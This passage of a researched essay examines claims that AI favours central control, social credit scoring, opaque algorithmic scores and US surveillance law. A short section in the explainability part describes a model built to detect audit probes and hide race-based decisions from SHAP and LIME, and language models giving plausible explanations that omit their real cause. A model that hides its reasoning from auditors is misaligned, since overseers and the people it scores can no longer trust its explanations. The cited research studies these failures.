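Vance had also raised a concern closer to his later one in the speech, but he applied it to money. He cited the Canadian truckers' protests of 2022, when the authorities ordered banks to freeze truckers' accounts. By February 2026 he had connected AI with surveillance, telling an interviewer that he worried about companies using it to watch Americans, about privacy, and still about political bias. In June he no longer mentioned bias, and he used "communist" to refer to what governments and corporations can find out about people.

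This is much closer to what Thiel said in 2019, which is one reason to suspect that he is the unnamed friend. Commentators took Vance to mean Thiel, but this is an inference. Thiel had once employed Vance, and *How Peter Thiel's network of right-wing techies* (Mathews, 2024) calls Vance Thiel's mentee and says Thiel introduced him to Trump. Like Vance's passage, Thiel's 2019 answer covers monitoring, "creepy social credit scoring things in China", and the fear these cause. Minutes later Thiel said that technology's supposed destruction of jobs "doesn't show up in any of the data", and Vance told Bartlett much the same. However, technology investors had been repeating the line for eight years by the time Vance used it, and he has other friends among them.

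Thiel himself later used "communist" to describe a supporter of AI regulation. At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June 2026, twelve days after the podcast came out, he accused Pope Leo XIV of unwittingly serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for such regulation, according to *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026). Thiel may think that regulation would concentrate AI in fewer hands, or that it would let China win, and either view is compatible with what he said in 2018. But a listener who knew only the two slogans would have trouble telling whether he associates communism with AI or with restraining it.

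### The argument under the slogan

The phrase still has a serious argument behind it, which people who use it seldom set out in full:

1. AI gets better with more pooled data and computing power.
2. Pooling favours whoever sits at the centre.
3. A centre that can see everyone can direct everyone.
4. So AI favours central control.

Whether the conclusion deserves the word "communist" depends on what the centre controls. At least three meanings are in play:

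- **Central economic planning.** The state decides what to produce and who gets it, in place of markets.
- **One-party political control.** A single party rules, and prevents anyone from organising against it.
- **Surveillance by anyone powerful.** Some large organisation, public or private, knows a great deal about everyone.

Vance's sentence names "governments and corporations", so it describes only surveillance by anyone powerful. A private company that spies on its customers for profit isn't planning an economy or running a one-party state. But "communist" is a strong charge because it evokes economic planning and party rule, with their shortages and secret police, which raises the question of how far AI helps with those too.

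### Does AI reward pooling?

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, a 2018 essay in The Atlantic, the historian Yuval Noah Harari made the best-known case that AI favors centralized power. He argued that democracies beat dictatorships in the twentieth century partly because they spread the work of processing information among many people and institutions. Gathering everything in one place was inefficient because no central office could read it all. Harari argued that machine learning could reverse this, since a government that ignored privacy and put complete records on a billion people in one database would train better algorithms than one that had partial records on a million. For example, a regime that ordered all its citizens to hand over their DNA and health records would have a large advantage in medical research.

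*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, provides direct evidence that state data helps AI companies. It compares Chinese face recognition companies whose police contracts gave them access to a lot of camera footage with those whose contracts gave them little. The companies with more footage went on to develop substantially more commercial software, which suggests that the data itself helped, not just the money or the prestige of having a government customer.

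But each further addition of data helps less. A team at the AI laboratory DeepMind fitted a formula to the errors of several hundred language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that remains however large both are. The exponents α and β both came out at roughly 0.3, so ten times the data halves the data part of the error. If the same rule held for Harari's databases, moving from a million people to ten million would halve that part of the error, a hundred million would cut it to a quarter, and a billion to an eighth. A country with a hundred million records would already have most of the benefit. The formula describes text, and medical or police records may behave differently, but such diminishing returns are common in machine learning.

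A more serious difficulty is that the argument conflates two kinds of pooling. A company pools text and computing power to train a capable model, while a watcher pools records about particular people to learn about them. The deanonymisation experiments used general-purpose models that companies had trained for other reasons, and they required no special database of the population. Someone who wants to spy on a town needs the town's records and a decent model, but not the enormous data centre used to train it.

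### Who ends up at the centre

Training does favour big organisations. Chris Dixon, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, said in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet* that AI on its current path would probably bring more consolidation and reward companies with "large amounts of data and capital". He gave this as a reason to invest in crypto as a counterweight, so he had a financial interest in the argument. He is probably still right about the cost of building the best models, since few companies can afford the chips.

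Central control is harder to maintain once a model has been trained. A finished model is a file, and copying it costs almost nothing. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without asking permission. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published the weights of many of their models. That counts against the idea that AI by nature belongs to central authority, because these companies operate under a Communist Party government.

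Hoffman's later view rests on this kind of diffusion. In *Superagency* (2025), he and Greg Beato reject the fear that AI will subject people to Orwellian compliance. KQED's *In “SuperAgency,” Reid Hoffman Argues AI Will Empower, not Diminish, Us* quotes their comparison with the car, which gave individuals "new superpowers of physical mobility". Perhaps unintentionally, the comparison also applies to surveillance. Cars did let people go where they liked, but they came with number plates, which now let police forces record where millions of drivers went.

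Wide access to AI tools weakens the claim that AI centralises power, but does little to ease concerns about surveillance. In February 2025 OpenAI described a group of accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring social media. The users said that the tool would send reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. The tool seems to have run on a version of Llama, a model that no government controlled and whose weights the American company Meta had published.

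Scale still matters for the most ambitious projects. Only a large state or a very large company could pay for a model to watch every camera in a country, and only a state could compel the cameras' owners to hand over the footage. So the premise holds for watching whole countries but largely fails for watching individuals.

Crypto, the libertarian technology in Thiel's pair, shows that a decentralised system need not be private. No single body runs Bitcoin, but its public ledger permanently records every payment. Once police or other investigators connect an address to a name, they can follow that person's money backwards and forwards for years, and specialist companies sell software for doing so.

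### From seeing people to planning for them

Thiel suggested that a government that got everything into one place could solve "Austrian Economics type problems". The most famous statement of those problems is *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) by Friedrich Hayek, an economist born in Vienna. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, as facts about particular times and places, and that no planner could collect it. Markets work without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin goes up and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know, or need to know, about the mine.

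AI weakens the part of Hayek's argument that rests on the volume of information. A planner in 1945 had clerks and monthly statistics, while one with AI could read every invoice, delivery note and sensor reading in the country. Other parts still hold. A foreman may be able to hear that a machine is about to fail, but no record of this exists for a model to read. A manufacturer may not know how much tin she could do without until a higher price forces her to experiment. People also lie to planners. Soviet factory managers hid how much their plants could produce because a good year brought a higher target the next year, and better software would still have relied on their false reports.

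Defenders of planning can point to large modern companies. *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), by Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, points out that giant retailers coordinate goods on the scale of a national economy through internal planning. This shows that planning can work on a larger scale than many economists once expected. But Walmart buys at market prices and finds out quickly when customers prefer another shop, and a planner for a whole economy would have neither advantage.

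Thiel partly conceded the point when he said communism might work politically but perhaps not economically. Later in the same session, he complained about the state of science and said that at too large a scale "it becomes impossible to actually know the particulars". That is close to Hayek's objection. AI may make some planning easier, but nobody has shown that it makes a centrally planned economy work. Vance did not mention planning.

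### From seeing people to ruling them

The case that AI helps one-party control is stronger than the case that it helps central planning, because a ruling party needs to know who is organising against it, not how much of every good people want. The best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman with Andrew Kao. They studied purchases of face recognition by combining almost three million Chinese government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of local unrest.

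Local authorities bought more face recognition in the months after unrest. To test whether it worked, the researchers used the weather, which affects how readily people gather outdoors and which the police do not control. Simply comparing places with and without the technology would have been misleading, because authorities buy most where they expect trouble. Weather that usually led to more unrest had a smaller effect in places that had already bought more face recognition. In the two years after their first government contract, the companies produced about 50% more software products than before.

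The party paid for AI that helped it stay in control, and its spending produced more AI. This supports the claim that watching people helps a government direct them, but the study measured protests that reached the news, so it provides little evidence about grievances people kept to themselves. It also covered only face recognition, before modern language models, in a country that was already a one-party state. To show that AI favours one-party states over others, researchers would have to compare them with democracies that bought the same cameras.

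Language models have since extended the effort from recognizing faces to analyzing language. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a user with likely links to a Chinese government body had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for tracking the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, by comparing their travel bookings with police records. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, describes how Chinese authorities use AI in censorship, policing and courts, and how state-backed researchers are building models for minority languages that can help to monitor what people say in them. OpenAI's evidence is weaker because it shows a tool being planned rather than used, and the company competes with Chinese firms. But the two accounts are consistent with each other and with the earlier procurement records.

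Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, three political scientists, gave the main reason for doubt in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), an essay in Foreign Affairs. Autocrats have always struggled to learn what their subjects think, because frightened people do not say. AI looks like a way round this, but it learns from the data that fear has already distorted:

1. People who expect punishment hide their complaints, and censors delete the complaints that do appear.
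2. A model trained on what is left finds a contented public.
3. The leader relies on the model and carries on with a policy that people hate.
4. No free press or opposition party is there to correct him, so the error grows.

The three argue that democracies also have feedback problems, such as algorithms that worsen political divisions. But elections and open argument give democracies more chances to notice a mistake.

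China's surveillance system did badly at warning the leadership that people had lost patience with strict Covid controls, but did rather better at finding those who protested. Surveillance was intense in November 2022, yet people in several cities protested, and the government dropped most of the controls within weeks. The police later traced many of the protesters, partly through their phones.

The objection therefore refutes only part of the premise. Finding a protester is much easier than finding out whether a policy is working, and a model can do it even if the leader who ordered it is badly informed about everything else. AI could make a one-party state both more durable and worse governed. Even with perfect information, though, the state would still need police officers willing to make the arrests.

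### Whether "fundamentally" is justified

The argument hardly needs its premises about the centre if the concern is surveillance by anyone powerful. Companies in market economies were collecting personal data long before language models, mostly to sell advertising. Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard scholar, described that business in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) and named it after capitalism, the opposite of communism. Her book describes much of what frightens Vance, namely private companies that know enough about people to predict and steer what they do.

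If one critic can reasonably call a practice communist and another can reasonably call it capitalist, neither word describes the technology. A fundamental property of AI should appear wherever people use it. The ability to read and match records at low cost does, and it is useful to a political party, a bank, an advertiser or a jealous ex-husband. Who benefits most depends on who has the records, who can pay to search them and what the law allows.

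AI does give an advantage to organisations that already hold data on very large numbers of people, and it helps a government that wants to suppress opposition find its opponents. This narrower claim is still troubling, and Vance could have made it without calling AI communist. The word leads an American audience to think of Beijing, but the culprit in his own example is a technology executive.

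## Social credit and scores nobody can explain

In both Vance's remarks about social credit and those about the beer, somebody records how a person behaves, turns the record into a judgement, and uses that judgement to decide what the person may do.

### What China actually runs

According to *China's social credit score*, an analysis by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that specialises in China, the single score that many people outside China imagine the state gives every citizen "simply does not exist". In that imagined system, AI raises the score for good behaviour and lowers it for bad. Chinese planners in the early 2000s took their inspiration from lenders' scores abroad, including Schufa in Germany and FICO in the United States, so the Chinese idea that Vance fears will reach America came partly from America.

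*China's Social Credit System in 2021* (Drinhausen and Brussee, 2021) points out that the original plan did not include a score for everyone either. Officials have mostly tried to build digital files that show whether firms and people obey the law. Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale who translates Chinese legislation, has made a similar argument since 2017.

The part of social credit closest to the popular picture is a court blacklist. Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court has published the names of people who defy court rulings, typically debtors who don't pay. People on the list may not buy air tickets, high-speed rail tickets or luxury goods, according to *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. One debtor, surnamed Gu, evaded the ban and made 25 trips abroad before a court convicted him.

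Courts added 1.033 million entries to the list in the first half of 2025, while about 1.1 million people cleared their records, according to court figures in GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025). The list shrank by 5.2 per cent in 2025, after its first fall in 2024, and courts now leave out debtors who have nothing to pay with, according to the Supreme People's Court's work report of March 2026. The list is a harsh way to collect debts, but it needs no AI. A ticket office only has to check a name against it, and debtors know which ruling put them on it.

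Most of the system concerns companies. Regulators record their fines, broken contracts and other offences, and inspect firms with bad records more often. A report for a commission that advises the US Congress (USCC, 2020) called the system a "disjointed mix" of national policies, local pilots and public-private agreements. In March 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026). The plan calls for common rules on rating firms, partly to help small ones borrow, according to Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026). Firms can also apply to have bad records removed under rules that took effect in April, according to *Corporate Reputation in China* by the law firm CMS. As of January 2026, China had not enacted a national law on social credit, according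 to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

Of about 330 Chinese cities, 19 have schemes that score their residents, according to *Assessing China's “National Model” Social Credit System*. This brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, summarises a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas.

The leadership of the Communist Party and the State Council set limits on such schemes in March 2025, in their *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System*. Local authorities may rate individuals to help decide rewards, but may not use private information to do so. Any measure that takes away someone's rights needs a basis in law or regulation. This protection is weaker than it sounds because local regulations count, so a local legislature can create the basis itself.

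The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer, who published a translation of the *Opinions*, thinks China once hoped for a single algorithmic system to steer everyone's behaviour. In his account, rival departments fought over the data, and China ended up with smaller projects instead. He adds that social credit has thrived in this tamer form, so the absence of a national score doesn't prove that China has abandoned the idea.

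Vance's beer example is closer to what a Chinese technology company does than to what the state does. Sesame Credit, from an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, rates users between 350 and 950 on their shopping, repayments, habits and social networks, according to Beijing Review. The company mostly rewards high scorers with conveniences such as faster loan approval, whereas Vance worries that people with low scores will be refused things.

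Researchers disagree about how much China's social credit system relies on AI. *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* describes a system that increasingly uses AI, face recognition and big data. MERICS calls social credit "lowly digitalized", and the 2025 *Opinions* mention blockchain and big data but not AI. A few ambitious cities could account for the difference. The Chinese police use AI heavily, but social credit still consists largely of lists, files and forms, so a system "powered by AI" would be fairly new even in China.

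### What it would take to refuse a beer

Vance's example has four parts, each of which already exists in the United States: data on the buyer, a model that turns the data into a score, a seller who checks the score, and no way for the buyer to learn the reason for the seller's decision or appeal it.

Car owners supply data without noticing. In March 2024, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that Kenn Dahl had asked the data broker LexisNexis for his file after his car insurance went up by 21 per cent. The file listed 640 trips in his family's Chevrolet, with every instance of hard braking. The manufacturer, General Motors, had passed on the data. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, announced a settlement that bars the company from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

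The most familiar model is the credit score. FICO's runs from 300 to 850. The company keeps the exact formula secret but publishes approximate weights: 35 per cent for paying on time, 30 per cent for the amount owed, and the rest for the length and type of credit history. When the FTC had about 1,000 people check their credit files, 26 per cent found an error that might affect their score. For 5 per cent of participants, corrections raised the score enough to make a cheaper car loan likely.

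Other scores are much less well known. Sift, a fraud-detection company, rates customers' trustworthiness for online businesses. Hill asked for her file in 2019 and received more than 400 pages, including her messages to Airbnb hosts and years of takeaway orders. Employers screen applicants in a similar way. Derek Mobley says companies using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a judge let his age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40, but did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

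Sellers already consult such records too. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan in California, and the dealer refused because his credit report linked him to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The credit bureau TransUnion had compared only first and last names. It had put similar alerts in the files of 8,185 people and sent 1,853 of those files to businesses. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that only the people whose files had been sent to businesses could sue over the alerts.

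PatronScan, a Canadian company, sells a device that reads driving licences and shows the doorman whether another venue on its network has flagged the person, so a bar can refuse a customer because of what happened in another bar. Susie Cagle described it in the online magazine OneZero in 2019. Something close to part of Vance's beer example therefore already exists, though it uses a shared blacklist and needs neither AI nor a score.

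Shops have used face recognition for the same purpose. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid ran it in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC said in 2023 that the system had produced thousands of false matches. It matched one stored photograph more than 900 times in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of another false match. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology.

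Banks can do more damage than any shop, because they can cut people off from their money. They check new customers against databases such as ChexSystems, which holds reports of overdrawn or misused accounts, and screen existing customers for fraud. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders, found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because of a faulty automated filter. Customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average.

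A seller may also serve a customer but charge them more. The FTC reported in January 2025 that firms selling personalised pricing tools had at least 250 clients, and that the tools could use location, browsing history and mouse movements. Its preliminary report did not measure how many people had paid more. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative published a test in which more than 400 volunteers looked up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, with gaps of up to 23 per cent. Instacart said it had varied prices at random, without using personal data, and it soon stopped doing so. The test shows that shoppers can see different prices without knowing it, but not that anyone based those prices on a personal profile.

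All four parts were present when Mary Louis, a security guard in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021. The screening company SafeRent gave her a score of 324 and recommended that the landlord decline her. Its report did not explain how it reached the score. Louis had a housing voucher that would cover much of the rent and references showing more than 15 years of on-time payments, but the management company told her it did "not accept appeals". She and other tenants sued, arguing that the score did not account for vouchers and disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.275 million without admitting fault, and agreed not to score voucher holders for five years unless an independent body had validated its method.

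Louis lost a home, which matters far more than a beer. But most people accept that landlords and lenders need some way to judge applicants, as they always have. Vance's example is well chosen in that hardly anyone thinks a bartender needs to know more than a customer's age, how drunk they are and whether they can pay.

### Why "nobody" may understand a score

The sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three kinds of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). A company may hide its method, the public may lack the training to follow it, or the model may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Only the third kind fits Vance's phrase "nobody actually understands". FICO's staff know how FICO's formula works, and Louis's problem was that SafeRent did not explain its score to her.

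Engineers can inspect every number in a complicated model and calculate any score exactly. But they often cannot state the reason for a score in a sentence, because the effect of one fact depends on hundreds of others. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives this as a reason for regulation, noting that "it is often not possible to find out why" an AI system reached a decision.

Researchers have built tools that try to recover reasons. One of the most popular, SHAP, borrows a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a team:

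contribution of a fact = the average, over every order in which the facts could be added, of (score with the fact − score just before it)

Suppose a score drops by 10 points if a customer has just moved house, by 10 if she pays with a prepaid card, and by 100 if both are true.

- If the move comes first, it costs 10 points and the card costs 90.
- If the card comes first, it costs 10 points and the move costs 90.
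- On average, each costs 50.

The customer learns that 50 lost points were attributed to her prepaid card, but her score would have been 90 points higher with an ordinary card. Both figures are correct because they measure different things. She probably wants the second, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation, meaning the smallest change that would have produced a different result. It shows her what she could change, but not whether the model should have counted prepaid cards against her.

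A dishonest company can also fool such tools, which feed a model many slightly altered cases and record how the score changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built a model that judged real cases purely by race but switched to a harmless rule when it detected one of these altered cases. The tools then often reported the harmless rule.

Language models pose a different problem because they readily give explanations that may be false. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a fluent explanation is still weak evidence of what caused a score. If a company used a language model to rate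 a customer's character from her messages, it could give her the model's explanation, but neither she nor the company would know whether it was true.

Some opaque scores are unnecessary. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) studied COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, which can draw on 137 facts about a defendant. They found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions predicted about as well. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use models simple enough to read for decisions this serious. Her advice suits tables of facts like these better than photographs or free text, where simple models do much worse.

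### A formula anyone can read

A score can be clear and still be unjust. Liu and Rona-Tas studied a Chinese city of one million people that they call Meritown, whose scheme is considered a national model. Every adult starts with 1,000 points and gains or loses points under 389 written rules. Police, banks and neighbourhood committees report what people do. Residents can see the rules and appeal online, so they are better off than Louis was in both respects.

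The scheme gives 50 points for 300 hours of volunteering and takes away 50 for abusing a family member, so one can cancel out the other. Of the 71 severe offences that lower a resident's grade at once, a quarter are political, and two-thirds of those involve petitioning the local government, which is legal. Rural residents are the target of 28 per cent of penalties but are eligible for only 6 per cent of rewards, compared with 12 per cent and 48 per cent for urban residents. People with the top grade get cheaper heating, and those with the lowest face police monitoring, according to SCCEI.

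In an even simpler American case, the tutoring company iTutorGroup programmed its software to reject female applicants aged 55 or over and male applicants aged 60 or over, according to the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The agency found out after one applicant applied twice with different birth dates and got an interview only with the later one. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000. The rule was easy to understand, but the company had not told applicants about it.

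These cases involve distinct complaints that Vance's sentence combines. A person may object that a score is secret, that it is wrong, or that someone is using it for an improper purpose, and any of these can be true without the others. In 2019, for instance, several couples complained that the Apple Card gave husbands far higher credit limits than wives. New York's financial regulator examined nearly 400,000 applications and found no unlawful discrimination, but it criticised how hard it was for customers to learn the reasons for decisions.

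Madison Square Garden Entertainment, which runs several New York venues, is the opposite case. It used face recognition to keep out lawyers from firms that were suing it, and told the firms so. In 2022, guards at Radio City Music Hall turned away Kelly Conlon, who had brought her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show. The system had identified her correctly, and she worked for one of the firms, though not on the case.

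| Case | Secret? | Wrong? | Beyond its proper purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Card limits | Partly | No unlawful bias found | No |
| Rite Aid's face matches | Yes | Often | No, shops may guard against theft |
| Madison Square Garden's ban on lawyers | No | No | Yes |
| Meritown's points | No | Depends on who reports | Yes |

Disclosure reduces secrecy, and tests and appeals help with errors, but only a limit on what a venue may use face recognition for would have got Conlon into the show. More accurate scores can make overreach worse, because a blacklist is harder to escape when the system never misidentifies a face.

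### What American law requires

American law gives people the strongest right to an explanation when they are refused credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The CFPB told lenders in 2022 that this applies however complex their models are, so a lender that cannot find out why its model rejected someone cannot lawfully use the model for that decision.

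The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers more kinds of business but requires less of them. A landlord, employer or insurer that acts against someone because of a report from an outside company must say so and name the company. The person can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. The landlord does not have to explain the decision itself.

The 1974 law covers credit, so it would not require a bartender to explain why he refused to serve someone. The 1970 law might help if a company gathered information on people's character and sold scores to bars that used them to decide whom to serve. Those scores could well count as consumer reports. But the 1970 law largely exempts a business that relies on its own dealings with its customers. These laws would therefore restrict Vance's tech CEO least if he owned both the bar and the algorithm, which is roughly the position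 of a large online shop.

Federal agencies have recently pulled back. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including a 2024 circular that applied the 1970 law to algorithmic scores of workers. That November it proposed to stop treating a neutral-looking lending rule as discrimination merely because it harms one group more than others. Withdrawing the guidance did not repeal the law, and people can still sue, but they have less official help.

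Some states have gone further. Since November 2025, many businesses in New York have had to tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price. This addresses the complaint about secrecy but does not change the price. From 1 January 2027, businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decisions, which require notice, a right to an explanation and, in some cases, a right to opt out. The rules cover "significant" decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care, so they would not apply to the beer example. Colorado passed a broad law on such decisions in 2024 but delayed it in 2025 after businesses objected.

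### The European ban

The European Union forbids some scores outright. Article 5 of its AI Act covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or by "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics", in the wording that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces. A score of this sort is illegal if it leads to either of two results:

- bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from
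- bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour

The ban binds companies as well as governments. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the privacy think tank FPF, it can apply even when one organisation produces the score and another uses it, or when a human makes the final decision, provided the score weighs heavily enough. One of the European Commission's examples of a forbidden system is a government programme that rates citizens on their social life, online activity, purchases and punctuality in paying bills. Another is a system that an insurer uses to decide who can get life insurance based on people's spending and financial information, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

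Ordinary credit scoring remains lawful if it uses relevant financial data and treats people proportionately. Fraud detection can also be lawful under similar conditions. Dahl's case would probably fall outside the ban because driving habits are obviously connected to car insurance, though the way the data was shared might still breach European privacy law.

A tech company that refused someone a beer because of her social media posts would almost certainly violate the ban. A bar that used AI to track who started fights on its premises, and refused to serve those people, probably would not. Neither outcome depends on whether anyone can understand the score. The ban therefore addresses Vance's complaint about being shut out of an ordinary purchase, but leaves his complaint about incomprehensible algorithms to other laws.

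The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a lender relies heavily on a score from Schufa, a German credit agency, producing the score can itself count as such a decision. In 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that she was entitled to meaningful information about how the check had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

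The ban on social scoring has applied since 2 February 2025, and penalties of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover have applied since that August. Authorities had announced no action under the ban when FPF reviewed it, so nobody yet knows how strictly they will read "unrelated" or "disproportionate". In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for amendments that postponed some of the Act's other duties, according to its *AI Act* (2026) press release. The amendments left the ban in place, and the European Commission lists social scoring among nine forbidden practices. Wider enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported.

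Vance has attacked European technology regulation as excessive, most prominently in his Paris speech of February 2025, but this part of the AI Act forbids almost exactly what he told Bartlett he fears. He could reasonably favour this ban and still think the Act as a whole burdens companies with too much paperwork. A ban on a single practice costs very little to a firm that never meant to engage in it, unlike a duty to document every hiring tool.

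Texas has already taken this route with a law that its Republican governor signed in 2025. The law, in force since January 2026, forbids government bodies to use AI for social scoring, in wording close to Europe's. The ban does not cover private companies, so the tech CEO in Vance's example could continue in Texas. Extending it to companies like his would also bring back some of what Vance dislikes about Europe. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says on its *Prohibited practices* page that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. Someone would have to decide which scores are fair in which settings, and companies would not know the answer in advance.

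## What US law lets the government do, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Unlike the European ban and the Texas law, which restrict what an organisation may do with information about people, American surveillance law mostly restricts how the government gets that information. It sets far fewer limits on what officials do with it afterwards, which matters more now that they can use AI to learn much more from data they lawfully hold.

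In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought publicly with Anthropic over how it could use the company's Claude models. The department wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful uses" of their models, meaning anything the law does not forbid. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans. The two sides would have had much less to fight about if the law already clearly forbade all such surveillance.

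### Unlawful surveillance and mass surveillance

The law can permit mass surveillance and forbid watching a single suspect, because the legality of surveillance does not depend on how many people it covers.

| | Targeted | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful** | Police tap one suspect's phone with a court order | An agency buys phone locations for a whole city (lawful in the government's view) |
| **Unlawful** | Police tap one suspect's phone without an order | The National Security Agency (NSA) collects records of almost every American phone call |

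For years the government treated its phone records programme as lawful. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two groups that campaign for privacy, recount the programme's history in a brief supporting Anthropic, filed with their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026). A law let the government demand business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. Officials decided that nearly all domestic call records were relevant, because a few might prove useful one day. The secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance accepted this reading. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed the programme, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it.

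The surveillance was the same before and after the ruling. A contract that permitted "all lawful uses" would have permitted it for most of that time, because the only people who knew about it thought it was lawful or said they did.

### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures". A warrant requires probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and must describe where police will search and what they are looking for (text reproduced in Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). Since 1967, courts have generally asked whether officials intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Such an intrusion counts as a search and usually requires a warrant.

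These conditions suit targeted surveillance. An official who wants to watch a million people cannot show probable cause for each of them, so a warrant requirement rules out most mass surveillance in practice. How much mass surveillance the government can legally do therefore depends heavily on which activities count as searches.

The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that people have no protected privacy in their bank's records, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that they have none in the numbers they dial. Under this reasoning, which lawyers call the third-party doctrine, someone who hands information to a company accepts the risk that the company will pass it on. The doctrine exposed a few kinds of paper record in 1979, but today it could cover most of what a phone does.

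*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the location data police can collect without a warrant. Police investigating a string of shop robberies had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's location records from his phone companies without one. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that obtaining even seven days of such records was a search. The ACLU and CDT stress the majority's reasons: the records were cheap to compile, covered everyone, and let police trace the past movements of someone who wasn't a suspect when the data was collected. These reasons also apply to AI-assisted surveillance, but the ruling was about phone companies' records.

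The court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026, eleven days after Vance's interview came out. The case concerned a geofence warrant, which requires a company to provide data on every phone that was inside an area at a certain time. After a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia, police asked Google which phones had been within 150 metres of the bank. Google supplied locations for 19 accounts, without names. Police then got two hours of movements for nine of the accounts and the names behind three, including Okello Chatrie's.

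The justices held 6 to 3 that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that phone users do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that Chatrie had no such expectation of privacy. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that the majority ruled this way even though the police had asked for only two hours of data. *Carpenter* had left open whether obtaining data for such a short period counted as a search.

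The court left it to the lower courts to decide whether the warrant in the case was valid, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. Their answer matters for mass surveillance because the police had good reason to think the robber carried a phone, but no particular reason to suspect any of the 19 account holders. If judges accept such warrants, police will still be able to search a crowd for an unknown suspect after persuading a judge. Otherwise, police will no longer be able to use the technique, at least for data that they demand.

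### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

Agencies can buy data from brokers instead of demanding it. According to the ACLU and CDT, the buyers have included the FBI, the IRS, immigration agencies and several parts of the Department of Defense.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which works for the military, told Congress in a January 2021 memorandum that it had been buying such data for two and a half years. It kept American location data in a separate database, which staff could search with the agency's approval but without a judge's. The agency had approved five searches in that time, too few to suggest mass surveillance, but it had set the limits on searches itself and could change them.

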